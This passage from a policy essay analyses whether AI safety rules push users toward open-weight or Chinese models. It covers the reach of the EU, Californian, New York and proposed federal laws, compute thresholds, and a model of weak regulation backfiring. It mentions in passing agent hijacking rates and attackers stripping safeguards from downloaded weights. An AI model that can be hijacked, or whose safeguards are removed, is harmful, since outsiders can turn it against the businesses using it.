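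The penalty is more likely to come from governments and competitors, because they can act on a published danger. Some observers explained the June suspension this way, though the government did not. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores, OpenAI's president responded within days with a public warning about such open-weight models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3 was more capable than its predecessor, so it might have drawn the warning even without the scores. But if developers conclude that publishing such scores brings only trouble, they may release their next models without them.

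### Businesses, attackers and defenders

If a business uses a model to translate documents or summarise reports, it hardly matters whether the model would refuse to write malware. In such work, a good open-weight model probably does about as much harm per use as a closed one. If the business hosts the model privately, no data goes back to the developer either. Political bias could matter for some work. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

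The risk is higher for a business that gives an AI agent access to its email and files, because an outsider could hijack the agent. In the earlier example, a rule raised the price by 2% and made the frontier model 5% safer, and it backfired only if the substitute did more than three times the original's harm. DeepSeek's 2025 models, with 12 times the hijacking rate of the American models, could have exceeded that threshold for this kind of work. GLM-5.2 is much closer to the American models and might not exceed it.

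The third premise often holds for attackers, since the best open-weight models can already carry out some serious attacks and rarely refuse. But an attacker whom Claude refuses to help has a reason to use an open-weight model whether or not a government regulates Claude. A testing rule that added 2% to the price would cause very few attackers to switch, because most of those who prefer a model without refusals would have switched already. The rule would therefore cause little of the harm that attackers do with open-weight models. A rule that made closed models refuse more would push more attackers to open-weight models, which are weaker tools for the hardest attacks.

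Defenders may gain from a substitute that refuses less. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack that American models refused to analyse. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Defenders who switch to a weaker model lose capability. Trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and a weaker model would probably have missed some of them. Open-weight models lag closed ones by about six months, so defenders have that long to find and repair such flaws before attackers can download a comparable tool, but only if defenders can use the best closed models during that time. An 18-day suspension, like the one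 in June, would use up about a tenth of it.

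## Can AI rules reach the substitutes?

The binding AI laws already cover most foreign and open-weight models on paper, but they are hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing. The US government's voluntary review excludes open-weight models. The fourth premise, that the law does not reach the substitute in time, therefore holds much better for some AI rules than for others.

### Who has to comply

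The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some duties, such as writing technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

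California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations and has no exemption for open-weight or foreign models. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 draft of a federal law with largely the same main duties as the state laws.

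The federal government's voluntary review of models before release is much narrower. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that the review covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which is clearly defined. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) also reports that open-weight models appear to have been left out. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

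Excluding open-weight models has a reasonable defence, since reviewing American ones would burden them and not their Chinese rivals. But it also lets a developer avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, the one form of release that nobody can reverse. TechCentral.ie reports another objection, that covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Those companies also may not feel free to refuse review. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, points out that the government suspended Anthropic's two models less than two weeks after the June order behind the review disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

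Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on 29 September. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open-weight models, signed the accord, but no Chinese or European company did. No regulator can enforce it yet, although the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

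Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. The chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which is hard to imagine happening in Beijing, though it is feasible in San Francisco. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

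The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how such a law could treat the substitutes. It covered any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that had trained a model above $10^{26}$ operations, and it gave releasing the weights as an example of a change that could require a new risk assessment. Breaking the reporting or verification rules carried a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and the US attorney general or participating state attorneys general could enforce those rules. Defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model carried a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the heaviest duties would have fallen on roughly five companies.

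| Rule | Same duty for an open-weight model? | Same duty for a foreign developer? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes above $10^{25}$ operations, partly exempt below | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | European Commission |
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Yes, on paper | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Yes | Yes, on paper | State attorney general |
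| US voluntary review | No | Unclear | Nobody, formally |
| White House accord | Apparently, for the six signatories | No foreign signatories | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Yes | Yes, on paper | US and state attorneys general |

California's rules may apply on paper, but they are hardest to enforce against a company like DeepSeek, which can put its weights on a website without having an office, a bank account or a customer in the state. A court could fine the company, but collecting the money would be harder.

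### Efficient models can fall below the threshold

All the binding rules in the table use computing power as a stand-in for capability, so two equally capable models can carry different duties if one took less computing to train. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

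$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

The computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 was a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. V3 was the basis for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. The European Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

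As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models. The July FRONTIER text would have made this worse, because it let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

### The same duty for every model

The most direct remedy is to base duties on what a model can do, regardless of who made it or how they release it. This is the AI counterpart of a class rule for chemicals. It can remove the advantage of switching, because any other model of equal ability will have passed the same tests. A 2025 Senate bill went some way towards this by making government testing mandatory for any developer above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

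The main objection is that a universal rule may bind only the companies that regulators can reach. If American open-weight developers have to comply and Chinese ones can ignore the law, people who want downloadable models will move from tested models to untested ones. The rule would then cause the substitution it was meant to prevent. Developers also can't meet some duties, such as monitoring users and cutting off abusers, once the weights are public, so requiring these duties of every developer would in effect ban open release.

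### Duties on companies that host models

The US government can't easily fine a company in Beijing, but it can fine the American companies that run Chinese models for customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among them. The law could require these hosts to watch for abuse and to offer only models that have passed an independent evaluation. This would reach most businesses, because few want to run a large model themselves. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware.

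But an attacker doesn't need full capacity, and can rent servers by the hour or use a host in another country. Duties on hosts would therefore do much more to protect a business from an easily hijacked AI agent than to protect anyone from a criminal gang.

Rules that apply only to companies further down the chain can also have a perverse effect on the original developer, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show with a mathematical model. A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to safety level $\beta_0$. A "specialist" then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to $\beta_1$. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, their profits are

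$$U_G = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - \beta_0^2 \qquad\qquad U_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

where $U_G$ is the generalist's profit and $U_D$ is the specialist's. The squared terms are the costs, so each further improvement in safety is more expensive than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5.

Now suppose that a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The generalist stops spending on safety, because it knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 even when starting from nothing. The specialist does all the safety work, barely makes a profit and goes no further than the law requires, so the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

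| Minimum safety required | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety by up to a quarter, while a minimum of 0.5 or more can't lower it. Strong rules on both companies double the safety level and make both richer. Each company gains if both invest more, but without the rules neither could trust the other to do it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split of the revenue that gives each company a share, some weak rule on the specialist alone lowers safety.

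The result depends on strong assumptions: customers pay more for safety, costs rise with the square of the improvement, and everyone obeys the law. The most important assumption here is that there is only one generalist, so the specialist can't respond to regulation by switching to a foreign or open-weight model. The model gives good reason to avoid weak rules on deployers alone, but its favorable result for strong rules may not hold if an unregulated rival enters the market.

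The warning also applies less to many open-weight models. A developer that gives away its weights may receive no revenue from the companies that host them. In the model, a generalist with no share of the revenue already spends nothing on safety, so a rule on the hosts can't make it spend less.

### Government buyers and government testers

Governments can also refuse to buy models that nobody has evaluated. They can apply this condition to every developer without needing a foreign court to enforce it, and a supplier that wants the contract may meet the standard for all its customers, as furniture makers did when they followed California's flammability test nationwide. The July FRONTIER Act would have left states free to set such conditions. But procurement rules cover only what governments buy, so they would do nothing about attackers and little about private companies that never sell to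 the state.

Government testing of released models reaches further. The American and British institutes have already tested leading Chinese models. Publishing the results helps businesses choose between models and helps defenders see what attackers will soon be able to do. But this testing comes too late to stop a release, and it protects people only if someone acts on the results.

Governments might also publicise test results selectively. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If officials reported only on Chinese models, a poorly tested American model could look safe merely because nobody had criticised it. It would be better to run the same tests on both and publish all the results.

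### Offering a better substitute

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes giving AI companies the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular and therefore hard to plan around.

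This is the only remedy of these meant to improve the substitute instead of restricting it. A business that wants a cheap model it can run itself could choose a tested one, and competition among hosts would keep the price low.

The main objection is that attackers could download the American models too, and remove their safeguards. Releasing an American model adds little danger if a Chinese model of equal ability is already public, but a model that is well ahead would give attackers capabilities they couldn't already get. The safest version of the proposal would therefore release models that roughly match the best open-weight ones available, though customers would then have less reason to switch. An evaluation would also need to test the model with its safeguards removed, since an attacker would use it that way.

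### An agreement with China

Only the Chinese government can reliably stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Webster argues that the government has the power to do so but has not decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable and for better safeguards against losing control of it.

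Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already monitors China's internet closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. So far, officials have evidently not considered the risks from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open releases also benefit China by attracting investment and goodwill and by letting foreign companies supply the computing power that Chinese companies lack because of American limits on chip exports.

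Some signs, including Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 for security checks, suggest that China could restrict its releases, but there is no good evidence that it is about to. An agreement with the US would make restrictions more likely, since each side could stop worrying that the other would gain from its caution. But President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Each government would also need a way to check that the other was complying, and developers in other countries could still publish their own models.

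### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

When a government bans a chemical, factories stop making it and people gradually use up or throw away what is left, though this can take decades, as it has for PentaBDE in old sofas. A downloaded AI model doesn't run out, because anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but the order doesn't delete existing copies, and no law can recall them all. For open-weight models, acting "in time" therefore has to mean acting before release, a stricter deadline than any chemical regulator has faced.

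Models also become outdated much faster than chemicals. BPS has been in till receipts for nearly 20 years, while a popular model may lose most of its users within months. A bad substitution in ordinary business use therefore doesn't last as long, because customers will soon choose again and regulators get another chance to influence the choice. This turnover doesn't help much with attackers, who can keep using an old model as long as it works against their targets.

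Another difference is that a regulated AI model can help create its own substitute. Developers can use distillation to train a cheaper model to imitate a better one, and the Manhattan Institute reports that American companies keep even the weights of their older models private partly because they fear this. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, a rule that delays American frontier models would also delay some of the models that users might switch to, whereas restricting BPA did not slow the arrival of BPS.

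Rapid progress in AI weakens laws most when they take effect slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, according to Hashim and colleagues. If open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, the open-weight models available when those measures took effect would match the best closed models released a year after the Act passed.
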